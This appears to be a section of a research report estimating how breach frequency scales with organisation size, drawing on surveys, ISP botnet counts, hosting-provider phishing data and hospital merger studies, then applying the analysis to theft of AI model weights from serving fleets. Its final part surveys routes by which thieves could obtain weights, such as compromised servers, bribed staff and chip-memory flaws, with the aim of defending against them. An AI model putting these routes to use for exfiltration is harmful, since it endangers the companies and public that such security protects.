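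Differences in disclosure alone could plausibly explain why the exponent is about 0.15 in surveys but 0.5 in public records. For that to be true over a thousandfold range of size, a noticed incident at the largest firms would have to be 11 times as likely to become public as one at the smallest (55% against 5%, for example). But part of the gap may arise because surveys count many trivial attacks, and the more damaging types of attack in the British data tend to have higher exponents.

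The bias should also fade as firms grow, because neither chance can exceed 100%. In the example, a firm with 10,000 employees could notice at most 1.1 times as large a share of its breaches as one with 1,000. The recorded slope should therefore be closer to the true one among the largest companies. This may partly explain why Cyentia's exponent for all registered firms falls as revenue rises.

Even if every breach were recorded, large firms could have more of them for reasons other than their number of employees. *Understanding cyber risk drivers and impacts on firms*, which combines Bank of Italy survey data with company accounts from 2014 to 2022, finds that firms that adopt cloud computing and online sales have a significantly higher risk of attack. If larger firms use more of both, these technologies account for some of the effect of size.

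### Breaches by the firm's own staff

Employees can also be the source of a breach, and if each one had the same small chance q of causing one in a year, a firm with n employees would have an annual probability of

1 − (1 − q)^n

When q is small, the rate is then almost exactly proportional to the number of employees (an exponent of 1). In the British survey, the rate seems to rise much more slowly. DSIT found that staff had accessed files or networks without authorisation at 1% of all businesses, 3% of those with 50 to 249 employees and 6% of those with 250 or more. If typical businesses in the middle group have 100 employees, q is about 0.03% a year. A business with 600 employees should then have a 17% chance of such an incident, nearly three times the 6% reported for the largest group.

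From all businesses to the largest, the number of incidents rises with roughly the 0.4 power of the number of employees, and the rate per employee is about a twentieth as high at the largest. This estimate is rough because only about nine large businesses reported an incident. Large organisations may restrict each person's access more tightly, and their survey respondents may never hear about most of these incidents.

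Most of these incidents probably involve no theft, and some are accidents, such as an employee opening a folder that should have been locked. Chen and Durumeric classify insider theft separately, as cases in which a current or former employee takes personal information, for example by sending files to a private email address. Most types of breach in their data were most common at companies with more than 10,000 employees, and insider theft is not among the main exceptions they list. But without the total number of employees at companies of each size, their data cannot show whether the rate per employee rises or falls with company size. For theft of model weights, the number of people with access matters more than the total number of employees.

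## Does the number of compromised machines rise in proportion to the number of machines?

Among internet providers and web-hosting companies, the number of compromised machines or websites rises almost in proportion to size, with a size exponent of roughly 0.8 to 1, which is higher than most of the exponents for breaches at companies. Both results can be right because compromised machines and breaches are different outcomes. An organisation with twice as many infected machines does not necessarily suffer twice as many breaches, and its chance of having at least one infected machine may hardly change.

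Researchers can count compromised machines from outside an organisation by watching which machines send spam or scan the internet for new victims. Unlike surveys and breach records, these counts do not depend on the organisation noticing or reporting anything.

### Infected machines at internet providers

*The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) has the largest early count, covering 200 internet providers in 40 countries. The researchers used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had published or used, so nearly everything it received was spam. At the time, networks of infected machines sent an estimated 80% to 90% of all spam. Between 2005 and 2008 the trap logged 138 million IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet), which the researchers traced to providers with between 3,000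 and 44 million subscribers.

On logarithmic axes, the number of subscribers a provider had explained 43% of the variation in its number of spam-sending addresses. Larger providers had slightly fewer such addresses per subscriber, which contradicts a common belief that they neglect security because they are too large for others to block. Van Eeten and colleagues suggest that the belief persists because the same large providers keep appearing on lists of the worst offenders. Fifty providers accounted for over half of the spam-sending addresses worldwide.

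Two regression coefficients in the paper, 0.56 for small providers and 0.43 for large ones, are not size exponents. The paper's text treats them as the percentage rise in infections for each 1% rise in subscribers, but its table gives them as standardised coefficients, which are measured in standard deviations. Combining the 43% with the rank correlation of −0.17 between subscribers and infected addresses per subscriber gives a better estimate of the exponent, about 0.83, if the rank correlation is close to the ordinary correlation between the logarithms. Another regression in the paper, which also accounts for software piracy, education and international agreements on cybercrime, implies an exponent of about 0.9 for providers without cable service and slightly more than 1 for those with it.

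The number of IP addresses is only a rough measure of the number of machines, because several machines can share one address and a single machine can have many addresses over a year. At one provider, the trap logged more addresses in a year than the provider had subscribers. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with daily averages, which reduce the double counting of machines whose addresses change, and found the same patterns.

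*Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez et al., 2021) found a similar relation for Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected household devices, often by trying factory-set passwords. Among 342 broadband providers in 83 countries, the number of subscribers explained 55% of the variation in infections. As with a correlation, we can't work out the exponent from this percentage.

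Providers with similar numbers of subscribers still differed about a hundredfold in the number of spam-sending addresses and up to a thousandfold in Mirai infections. Some of this difference seems to come from how well providers clean up their networks. The quarter of providers that did most to reduce other infections on connected devices had Mirai infection rates 48% lower than the quarter that did least. An exponent near 1 therefore describes the average well, but it poorly predicts how many compromised machines any one provider will have.

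### Hacked websites at hosting companies

Data on hosting companies, which rent out space for websites, allow a more direct calculation. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) matched 45,358 hosting providers to the 131,018 domains (web addresses such as example.com) that one industry group listed for phishing in 2015. Most phishing pages sit on websites that criminals have broken into. The study fitted a Poisson regression with up to three measures of provider size: the number of IP addresses assigned to the provider, the number of addresses that host websites, and the number of domains.

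Their coefficients need converting because the model predicts the natural logarithm of the count from base-10 logarithms of size. Dividing a coefficient by 2.303 gives the size exponent, so a coefficient of 2.303 means exact proportionality. The paper compares its coefficient of 1.186 on assigned addresses with 1, the value it gives for a simple count per address, without making this conversion. The count therefore appears to rise faster than in proportion to addresses, when the exponent is only 0.52.

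When a model has several measures of size, the sum of their exponents shows how the count scales for a provider that is larger on every measure by the same factor. The table gives these sums, along with two from *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues, 2017). *Herding Vulnerable Cats* covers 1,259 providers of shared hosting, in which many websites run on the same server, and counts domains listed for phishing or malware in the second half of 2016.

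| Hosting providers | Outcome | Measures of size | Variation explained | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45,358 of all kinds | Phishing | Assigned addresses | 22% | 0.52 |
| 45,358 of all kinds | Phishing | Assigned addresses and addresses hosting websites | 65% | 0.85 |
| 45,358 of all kinds | Phishing | Both kinds of address, and domains | 83% | 0.90 |
| 1,259 with shared hosting | Phishing | Shared addresses and domains | 71% | 0.95 |
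| 1,259 with shared hosting | Malware | Shared addresses and domains | 71% | 0.89 |

The two exponents for shared hosting have standard errors of at most 0.09, so neither differs clearly from 1. The exponent of 0.90 for all hosting providers is probably a little below 1, even with its standard error widened for overdispersion. A second list of phishing sites gives 0.92 for the same providers. Researchers at Delft University of Technology led all of these studies, and the two hosting studies share some of their sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams using separate data.

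In the shared-hosting study, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues also tested whether differences in security distort the exponent. They scanned 442,684 domains for 15 features, such as whether the software was up to date, and combined them into four measures of security effort. With all four held constant, the exponent was 1.07 for phishing and 0.87 for malware, close to the original values. Security still had a large effect at any given size. The tenth of providers with the best web-application security had less than a quarter as much phishing as the tenth with the worst. But large and small providers do not seem to differ enough in security to change the exponent much.

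Whether the number of domains or the number of addresses matters more seems to depend on the attack. With the number of addresses fixed, ten times as many domains meant 4.5 times as much phishing, while ten times as many addresses with the number of domains fixed meant only twice as much. For malware, ten times as many addresses meant five times as much, and ten times as many domains meant 1.6 times as much, again with the other number fixed. One possible reason is that phishers tend to break into individual customers' websites, while malware more often spreads across a server. Providers with more domains usually have more addresses too, so these separate effects are less certain than their sum.

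### Why only some machines count

The first three rows of the hosting table use the same providers and the same phishing sites, but the exponent ranges from 0.52 to 0.90 depending on how size is measured. Assigned addresses are a poor measure because many belong to broadband companies, which can have millions of addresses but host few websites that a phisher could use. If a size measure includes many irrelevant units, and large organisations have proportionally more of them than small ones, the exponent comes out too low.

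The exponents of 0.5 to 0.6 on revenue and market value are also consistent with breaches rising in proportion to the number of machines, since the number of machines may rise more slowly than revenue.

Counting every address equally also makes some networks look far more dangerous than others. Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) note in *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* that existing security scores typically count cases of abuse and sometimes adjust for a provider's advertised address space. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs)* (2026) gives scores of this kind for February to April 2026. A network run by Omegatech had 8,295 phishing attacks across 5,120 addresses, while one run by Amazon had 6,237 across about 20 million. The Omegatech network's rate per address was about 5,200 times the Amazon network's.

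An Omegatech server was not necessarily 5,200 times as easy to break into. Many of Amazon's addresses may serve no public website, and some phishers rent space from a host instead of breaking into someone else's site. We also cannot estimate a size exponent from these figures, because both networks come from a list of those with the most phishing. A network with only 5,000 addresses gets onto such a list only if it has an exceptionally high rate of phishing. The same kind of selection flattened Cyentia's figures for past victims.

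Machines within one organisation also differ in risk. An attacker can try to break into an internet-facing machine directly, but usually needs a foothold in the network to reach one behind it. Coalition's policyholders with an exposed Cisco firewall were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. A machine that administrators use to control others can be even more dangerous, because an attacker who takes it over may be able to control the others without breaking into each one.

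Suppose a company has 20 internet-facing machines, each with a breach rate of 1% a year, and 9,980 internal machines with a rate of 0.001% each. The internet-facing machines contribute 0.2 breaches a year and the internal ones 0.1, for a total of 0.3. Adding 10,000 internal machines doubles the number of machines but raises the breach rate by only a third. Adding 20 internet-facing machines raises it by two thirds, although the number of machines hardly changes. These rates are invented, but in general, if only one kind of machine grows in number, the total rate initially rises in proportion to that kind's share of the risk. A company's exponent on machines therefore depends on which machines it adds.

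### From infected machines to breaches

An internet provider with a million infected subscribers has not itself suffered a breach, because the machines belong to its customers. Even when a company's own laptop is infected, the malware may send spam without anyone taking the company's data. The breach rate from infections can be written as

breach rate = number of machines × infections per machine × chance that an infection leads to a breach

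If the last two factors stay the same as an organisation grows, breaches rise in proportion to machines. If large organisations contain infections better, breaches rise more slowly. For example, suppose infections rise as the 0.9 power of the number of machines, and the chance that each one leads to a breach falls as the −0.4 power. Breaches then rise as the 0.5 power, which is the square root of the number of machines. The provider and hosting studies count infected machines and abused websites, not what attackers went on to steal, so they can't be used to work out how the chance of an infection leading to a breach changes with size.

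Data on organisations' own machines are less clear. Leslie and colleagues fitted a negative binomial model to malware infections at 41 organisations. Taken at face value, its coefficient for the number of hosts means that an organisation with 32,000 hosts would have only 2.2 times as many infections as one with 500, if the model's other predictors were the same. The average exponent over this range is therefore about 0.2, and the upper end of a 95% confidence interval would be about 0.4.

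This seems to contradict the evidence from internet providers, but it is a weak test. Leslie and colleagues' formula uses the raw number of hosts, so it would fit a proportional relation badly, and some of their other predictors may also have risen with size. Still, a shallower slope within companies would not be surprising, because a company can require every employee to run the same protection, while an internet provider has much less control over its subscribers' computers.

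The chance of having any compromise at all follows a different pattern from the count. Noroozian, Ciere and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring the Security Performance of Providers from Noisy and Heterogenous Abuse Datasets*, combined seven lists of phishing and malware sites from 2015. Only 34% of hosting providers appeared on any list, but almost 99% of those with 10,000 or more domains did. The researchers then tested a simple explanation, in which every domain has the same chance p of abuse. The chance that a provider with n domains has at least one abused domain is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for breaches by a firm's own staff. The value of p that best fitted the data was 0.0025, or one domain in 400. With that value, the model gives:

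| Domains | Expected number of abused domains | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.075 | 7% |
| 300 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 3,000 | 7.5 | 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 75 | almost 100% |

The expected number of abused domains is exactly proportional to size throughout. The chance of having at least one rises about sevenfold from 30 domains to 300 but hardly at all beyond 3,000, because it cannot exceed 100%. The same ceiling lowers the exponents estimated from yes-or-no surveys.

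Noroozian and colleagues also simulated abuse by choosing domains at random, and the affected providers had much the same mix of sizes as the providers with recorded abuse. They conclude that the lists are not biased towards large providers. The simulation supports a roughly constant rate of *recorded* abuse per domain, but the result would be the same if large providers had less abuse per domain and the lists caught a larger share of it.

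The risk per domain also cannot be the same at every provider. If p were 0.0025 everywhere, a provider with 10,000 domains would have less than one chance in ten billion of avoiding abuse for a year, yet about 1% of providers that size or larger appeared on none of the lists. Some of them may have much better security, or host websites that criminals have little use for. Others may have had abuse that the lists missed. The researchers estimate that if every provider had at least one case a year, the seven lists together would include less than a tenth of all cases.

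### Ten thousand identical machines

The formula for at least one abused domain also assumes that each domain is abused independently of the others. This is a reasonable starting point for hosting, because thousands of different customers run the websites. In the shared-hosting study, the hosting provider explained 27% of the variation in the security of a website's server software and 20% for its web applications, but less than 8% for the two measures that depended more on the website's owner. Websites at the same provider are therefore only somewhat alike, whereas a company that installs the same software on every server can have machines that are much more alike.

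Suppose there are two fleets of 10,000 machines, and each machine has a 1% chance per year of having a flaw that an attacker finds and uses. In the first fleet, the flaws are independent. In the second, all the machines run identical software, so they share any flaw, and an attacker who can exploit it on one machine can exploit it on all of them.

| Machines | Expected number compromised, either fleet | Chance of at least one, independent flaws | Chance of at least one, shared flaw |
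|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 1% |

Both fleets of 10,000 machines average 100 compromised machines a year. The fleet with independent flaws usually has between 80 and 120 a year, while the identical fleet has none in 99 years out of 100 and has all 10,000 compromised in the other year. For both kinds of fleet, the expected number of compromised machines rises in proportion to the number of machines (an exponent of 1). The chance that at least one machine is compromised is the same at any size for the identical fleet (an exponent of 0), but for the fleet with independent flaws it rises almost proportionally at first and then levels off near 100%.

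The average number of infected machines across many organisations is the same for these two fleets, but the variance around that average can help distinguish them. With independent flaws, the variance of the yearly count is about equal to its mean, while in the identical fleet it is 9,900 times the mean. In the hosting studies, the ratio of variance to mean after accounting for size was about 12 for phishing at all providers, 90 for phishing at shared hosts and 330 for malware at shared hosts. Cases therefore cluster at particular providers far more than they would if flaws were independent. Shared flaws could be one cause, but differences in security and in the kinds of customers would also increase the variance.

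Most real fleets lie between the two extremes. If the 10,000 machines are split into ten groups of 1,000, each with its own software and its own independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one compromised machine is 9.6%. With a hundred groups of 100, it is 63%. The risk from this kind of attack depends on the number of different configurations, so buying more machines of an existing type does not increase it. Variety helps a company that needs some of its machines to keep working, because one flaw cannot stop them all, but a company that would lose everything with its first compromised machine is safer if all its machines are identical.

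That advantage depends on two assumptions. The first is that the chance of a usable flaw stays at 1% as the fleet grows. An attacker who finds a flaw in the fleet of identical machines gains 10,000 machines at once, so a larger fleet may justify a longer search. But the owner has only one configuration to examine and can examine it more thoroughly.

The second assumption is that the machines stay identical, which requires every one of them to receive each security update. Suppose the software maker fixes a flaw and each machine independently has a 0.1% chance of missing the update. With 10 machines, there is a 1% chance that at least one remains vulnerable. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain, with about ten vulnerable machines on average. Whether one machine is vulnerable no longer depends on the others, so the risk again rises with the number of machines. Missed updates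 were far more common in the shared-hosting study, where 87% of the web servers whose software version the researchers could identify were unpatched.

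## Do more sites mean more breaches?

Organisations with more sites probably suffer more breaches, but how many more depends on what the sites share. Ten hospitals with separate networks and managers resemble the fleet of machines with independent flaws. If one office runs the same systems at all ten, they are closer to the fleet of identical machines. Researchers do not seem to have published an exponent for how breach frequency scales with the number of sites, but they have found that larger hospitals report more breaches, that breaches rise around the time of a merger, and that central control of IT is associated with fewer breaches.

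Hospitals are the best-studied case because US law requires health care organisations to report every breach that affects 500 or more people, and the size of each hospital is public.

### Breaches and the number of beds

Bai, Jiang and Flasher found 257 breaches at 216 American hospitals between late 2009 and 2016, and 33 of the hospitals had at least two. They could match 141 of the 216 to financial records. Those 141 had a median of 262 beds, compared with 134 for the 2,852 hospitals without a known breach, according to Healio's *Cybersecurity should be a research priority for hospitals* (2017).

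These figures allow a rough estimate of the exponent b, assuming that the logarithm of bed numbers follows a bell curve and that the chance of a breach is proportional to the number of beds raised to the power b. Under these assumptions, the curve for breached hospitals is the curve for all hospitals shifted upwards by b times its variance. The shift is ln(262 ÷ 134), or 0.67. The middle half of the hospitals without a breach had between 64 and 254 beds, which implies a variance of about 1.04 and an exponent of 0.67 ÷ 1.04, or 0.64. The breached hospitals had a narrower spread, which gives an exponent of 0.83. Only about 5% of hospitals had a breach, so the 100% limit on probability has little effect on either estimate.

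Teaching hospitals, which are often large, account for part of this exponent. Major teaching hospitals made up 37% of the hospitals that had a breach and 9% of those that didn't, so about 16% of them had a breach, compared with 3% of other hospitals. For size alone to explain that fivefold difference, teaching hospitals would need roughly seven to twelve times as many beds as other hospitals, which is unlikely. Teaching hospitals may also have more people passing through, more research systems and more data per patient.

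The number of beds also understates how much equipment and data a large hospital has. In *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, breached hospitals had 1.5 times as many beds as never-breached ones, but spent three times as much on IT equipment and nearly four times as much on IT staff. If IT spending generally rises faster than beds, breach frequency would scale with a lower exponent on IT spending than on beds.

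Studies have reached different conclusions about whether large hospitals are more at risk. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* describes a 2018 analysis of more than 6,000 health care facilities, which found that breaches were more likely at those with more beds, more outpatient visits or higher operating expenses. It also cites Angst and colleagues, who found that smaller, older and nonacademic hospitals were more likely to be breached. A model that holds the amount of IT constant could produce a result like theirs, because having more IT is one of the main ways in which size adds risk.

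As in the California data, the reporting threshold of 500 people probably makes the measured exponent too high, because a larger share of small hospitals' breaches is likely to fall below it. Half of the breaches that Bai and colleagues counted affected fewer than 1,847 people, which is not far above that threshold.

### Which causes multiply with sites?

Some kinds of breach should increase with every site. Each hospital has its own laptops to lose, paper files to throw away by mistake, and staff who might look up a neighbour's records. Hacking may not increase in the same way if all the sites use one network, because an attacker needs only one way in.

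*Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* sorts 6,612 breaches reported between October 2009 and December 2025 by cause. The last column is a judgement of what to expect, because the data do not record how many sites each organisation has.

| Cause | Breaches | Share | Should it grow with the number of sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other IT incidents | 3,633 | 54.9% | Not necessarily |
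| Unauthorised access or disclosure | 1,483 | 22.4% | Probably, with the staff at each site |
| Theft | 996 | 15.1% | Yes |
| Loss | 214 | 3.2% | Yes |
| Improper disposal | 114 | 1.7% | Yes |
| Other or several causes | 172 | 2.6% | Unclear |

A mixture of such causes can produce an exponent between 0 and 1 even if no single cause has an exponent in that range. Suppose a hospital with one site has this mix of breaches, and a group with ten sites has ten times as many thefts, losses and disposal errors but the same number of all other breaches. The group has 2.8 times as many breaches in total as the single hospital, which gives an exponent of 0.45. If the group also has ten times as many unauthorised access breaches, its total is 4.8 times as high and the exponent is 0.68.

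Under this model, the exponent should also rise as organisations grow, because local causes eventually outnumber central ones. In Cyentia's figures for all registered firms, the exponent falls instead, so a mixture of local and central causes cannot fully explain sublinear growth.

The mix of breach types has also changed over time. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, finds that "misconduct" breaches, which include loss, theft, improper disposal and unauthorised staff access, have become less common in recent years while ransomware has increased. Among her comparison hospitals, the chance of a misconduct breach over two years was 2.70%, compared with 0.52% for a hacking breach. An exponent from hospital data up to 2016 therefore probably reflects lost, stolen and misused records more than hacking.

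### Groups of hospitals

Most American hospitals belong to a group, but few groups are very large. The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts* (2025) counts 397 groups, of which 219 have one to five hospitals and only six have 100 or more. Any estimate of how breaches rise as the number of sites grows a hundredfold would depend heavily on those six groups.

Tanriverdi, Kwon and Im studied how the connections between hospitals affected breaches in 445 hospital groups from 2009 to 2017. They distinguish a *complicated* group, which has many parts that share information in structured ways, from a *complex* one, whose parts share it in unstructured ways. A group can become complex by buying hospitals and keeping their different record systems, with staff passing patient data between them as needed.

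The hospital groups with the most varied referrals between hospitals were 29% more likely than average to have a breach, according to *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure*, an article from Tanriverdi's business school, Texas McCombs. Groups that offered many types of medical service, or let member hospitals make strategic decisions, also had more breaches. A shared platform that puts all the data into common formats and uses the same security settings everywhere would reduce breaches by up to 47% in the most complicated groups.

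At an exponent of 0.6, an organisation would have to grow by about half to have 29% more breaches, and shrink to about a third of its size to have 47% fewer. How a group organises its data could therefore matter as much as a large difference in size. But 47% is the largest reduction in the study, and groups that build such platforms may also be better managed in other ways.

An earlier version of the research, *Data Breaches in Multihospital Systems* (2020), covered 446 hospital groups and found that standardising security across member hospitals reduces breaches. Neither account gives the effect of adding a hospital while keeping the variety of services and systems the same, which we would need to estimate a scaling exponent for the number of sites.

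The American Hospital Association's *Mergers help health systems keep patient data secure* (2019) argues that scale protects patients. It cites an investigation by ProPublica and the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, which reported that large hospital groups were better at protecting medical images such as X-rays. The association represents hospitals, many of which want to merge, but the claim could still be right. A group of 50 hospitals could have a much lower breach rate per hospital than an independent hospital and still have more breaches in total.

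### What happens when hospitals merge?

A merger shows what happens when an existing organisation adds a site, which a comparison across organisations cannot show. But hospitals that merge may differ from those that do not. For example, a hospital short of money may have both weak security and a reason to sell.

Clement addresses this by comparing merging hospitals with hospitals that would merge later. For a deal signed in July 2014, she would compare breaches from July 2013 to July 2015 at the hospitals in that deal with breaches over the same period at hospitals whose own deals closed in July 2016 or later. Both groups eventually merge, so they should differ mainly in timing. She repeats this for each deal and combines the results, a method called stacked difference-in-differences. The deals closed between 2009 and 2022, and the outcome is whether the buyer, the target or the seller reported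 a breach.

| Type of breach | Hospitals that merged later | Merging hospitals | Estimated effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.22% | 6.06% | 4.2 |
| Misconduct, including loss and theft | 2.70% | 3.46% | 0.6 |
| Hacking | 0.52% | 2.60% | 3.6 |
| Hacking, before signing | 0.14% | 1.41% | 2.0 |
| Hacking, after signing | 0.38% | 1.19% | 1.6 |

The last column comes from regressions that account for other differences, so it does not equal the gap between the first two. The effect on all breaches has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points, and the effect on misconduct is too small to distinguish from zero.

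Clement found that the chance of a breach among all the parties to a deal nearly doubled. An exponent from comparing organisations would have predicted the wrong direction. If two equal hospitals merge and the exponent is 0.6, the combined hospital should have 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as many breaches as each had before, which is 24% fewer than the two had in total. If the exponent is 1, the total should stay the same.

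More than half of the rise in hacking came before the deal was signed, when the hospitals could not yet have connected their systems. Clement suggests that news of a merger attracts attackers, since a hospital that can afford to buy another can probably afford a ransom. IT staff may also be distracted, and outside auditors give attackers more people to impersonate. Alternatively, lawyers preparing a deal may make hospitals report breaches they would otherwise have kept quiet. Clement replies that more than a third of the increase was ransomware, which is hard to hide.

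Whatever the reason, this part of the rise is not an effect of having more machines or sites, though the rise after signing could be. Clement attributes the later rise to incompatible systems, between which staff have to move data, passwords and access rights. The estimates for each party are also consistent with an effect of growth. Buyers, the organisations that grow, saw their chance of a breach rise from 1.84% to 4.14%, while the separate effects for targets and sellers were not statistically significant.

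In 76 deals, the buyer was a private equity firm or a property investment trust, so there was no second hospital system to integrate. Seven breaches occurred around these deals, and all were misconduct rather than hacking. That fits the explanation, but the sample is small. At the average rate for merging hospitals, 76 deals would produce only about two hacking breaches, and the chance of seeing none would be about 14%.

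### Does the effect last?

Clement also extended the window to three years after signing and still found an effect of 3.5 percentage points. The longer window includes the first year too, so this does not show that the risk was still raised in the third year. The percentages are also hard to reconcile. Merging hospitals had a 2.5% chance of a breach in the four-year window but 6% in the two-year one, although a longer period should catch more breaches. The longer window needs comparison hospitals that merged even later, which changes the sample, and the lower figures may be averages over time.

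The design is poorly suited to detecting a permanent effect because the comparison hospitals eventually merge too. A separate analysis of recent deals also leaves the timing of the rise in hacking unclear. For 2018 to 2022, one of Clement's tables shows nearly all of the rise after signing, but another gives the same number for the period before signing.

Integrating an acquired hospital can take years. Clement cites research by Gaynor and colleagues on one hospital merger, in which a third of the acquired hospitals had the buyer's record system after three years and just under 58% after five. A group that buys another hospital every two or three years may never finish integrating, so even if each merger raises the breach rate only temporarily, the group's rate could stay higher indefinitely.

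Outside health care, too, companies that make more acquisitions have more breaches. Liang, Srinivas and Xue (2025), in *How Mergers and Acquisitions Increase Data Breaches*, found this among 5,072 American public companies followed from 2004 to 2021, with a stronger effect when buyer and target were dissimilar. Some of the overall rise may come from how breaches are counted, since the target's breaches are attributed to the buyer after the deal. That alone would not explain why dissimilar targets add more breaches, unless they are also larger or less secure.

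### Central and decentralised IT

Universities let us study central control without a merger. Many have faculties and laboratories that buy and run their own computers, much like separate sites, while others make these decisions in one office. *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020) examined 504 American institutions over four years and found fewer breaches at those with centralised IT decisions. The difference was greatest where the computing environment was most varied. An earlier version, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2017), reached the same conclusion with 505 institutions.

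Two likely biases would make the benefit of centralisation look smaller. A central office probably notices more breaches than scattered departments do, and some universities may centralise because they have just had a breach. A third bias could exaggerate the benefit, because large research universities may be both less centralised and more attractive to attackers, and a regression may not fully account for that. The finding for hospital groups that leave decisions to their members also suggests that centralisation helps, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to universities.

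### Adding a site to an existing organisation

Central control can reduce the number of breaches but make each one spread further. Clement writes that a ransomware attack on Universal Health Services in September 2020 damaged networks across about 400 facilities. Texas McCombs describes a later attack on Ascension, a group with 140 hospitals, that disabled clinical operations for nearly a month. Investigators traced the attack to one employee's computer.

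Suppose ten hospitals form a group, and each has a 2% chance per year that an attacker gets into its network. If they connect their networks, an attacker who gets into any one of them can reach everything.

| Arrangement | Chance of entry at each site | Expected entries per year, whole group | Chance that an attacker reaches the first hospital's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 2% | 0.02 | 2% |
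| Ten, separate networks | 2% | 0.20 | 2% |
| Ten, connected | 2% | 0.20 | 18% |
| Ten, connected, with better central security | 0.5% | 0.05 | 5% |

The second and third rows have the same number of breaches, so counting breaches would not distinguish them, although the risk to the first hospital's records is nine times as high in the third row. In the fourth row, central security prevents three quarters of the breaches, but those records are still at more than twice the risk they faced when the hospital was on its own. To bring that risk back to 2%, the group would have to cut the chance of entry at each site to 0.2%.

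Real networks usually fall between these cases. A hospital group, for example, can connect its hospitals for email but keep patient records behind further barriers. The effect of a new site depends on both how secure it is and how much access it gets.

The merger studies also cover only one way of growing. An acquired hospital brings its own software, suppliers, staff accounts and security flaws, whereas an organisation that builds a new site can copy the systems it already runs. Building a new site is closer to what a cloud company does when it opens another data centre, and it should cause less of the incompatibility that Clement describes. Researchers could test this by comparing hospital groups' breach rates after opening new sites with their rates after buying existing ones.

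## How do fleets that hold model weights differ from the organisations in the data?

When an AI company opens another data centre to serve a model, it copies the same weights there, so a thief has another place from which to take the whole model. A hospital group that buys a hospital instead gains a new set of patient records to protect. Each added machine therefore matters more for weight theft than it does in most breach data. But two things make added machines matter less: one team usually manages them all in the same way, and the most capable thieves would want the model however few machines ran it. Which effect is larger depends on the route a thief takes, so no scaling exponent from ordinary breaches applies directly to weight theft.

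### How weights reach the machines that use them

A company usually stores finished weights as encrypted files and keeps the keys in a separate system. To start a replica, a server fetches the files over the internal network, obtains a key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its AI chips. The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. That is more than one chip can hold, so each chip holds a part, and the chips exchange intermediate results as they compute a reply.

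*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights are laid out in a chip's memory, calls serving a high-risk phase for two reasons. The weights stay the same across millions of requests, and companies often serve models from rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites. RAND also describes a flaw from January 2024 that let one program read data, possibly including weights, that another program on the same machine had left in a graphics chip's memory.

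Encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a disk or taps a cable, but the chips have to compute with decrypted weights. On an ordinary server, the main processor handles the decrypted weights on their way to the chips, so an attacker who controls that processor can copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside protected hardware. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

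Hardware encryption of the weights still has gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, calls for each chip to decrypt the weights internally and encrypt everything again before the rest of the server can read it. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of this protection, and chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks.

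If confidential computing worked fully, taking over a server's main processor would give a thief only encrypted data. To read it, they would have to defeat the chips or the system that supplies their encryption keys. The whole fleet shares the key system and often the chip design, so this protection would lower the exponent on the number of servers.

### What should we count?

Suppose a model's weights take up 1.6 terabytes, each chip has room for 100 gigabytes of them, and each server has eight chips. A replica then needs 16 chips on two servers. Suppose also that a company runs 1,000 replicas in four data centres and lets 20 people copy the weights. It then increases its replicas tenfold without adding data centres or letting more people copy the weights.

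| Unit | Number now | After the growth | What a thief gets from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 16,000 | 160,000 | A sixteenth of the weights |
| Server | 2,000 | 20,000 | Half, or everything if it can fetch the files |
| Replica | 1,000 | 10,000 | Everything |
| Data centre's control system | 4 | 4 | Everything |
| Person who may copy the weights | 20 | 20 | Everything |

The right unit to count depends on how the thief gets in. If a fleet grows to ten times as many servers but the same 20 employees have access to the weights, a thief who breaks into servers one at a time has ten times as many targets, while one who bribes an employee still has 20. Programs that can read the weights are also targets, such as the software that loads them or helps engineers find faults.

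Splitting a replica across two servers could make the risk rise faster than the number of servers if a thief had to break into each server separately. Doubling the servers would then double the chance of getting each half of the weights and roughly quadruple the chance of getting both, as long as those chances were small. But the two servers are connected and nearly identical, so a thief who controls one can probably reach the other, which brings the exponent back towards 1.

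AI companies seldom publish how many replicas they run. The number of chips they own is a poor substitute, because many of those chips train models or serve other ones. Weights are also held outside the serving fleet. RAND lists five settings where a company may need to protect them: training, research, internal use, public service, and customers' own premises. If half the risk came from training and research, and the serving fleet's risk were proportional to its number of machines, doubling that fleet would raise the total risk by at most half.

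### Which routes to the weights depend on machines?

RAND's report describes 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. It draws on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND does not sort the 38 ways by whether they depend on the number of machines, so the last column below is this report's own judgement.

| Category | Example | Does the number of machines matter? |
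|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a flaw that an update would have fixed | Yes, if some machines miss updates |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an administrator into revealing a password | Little |
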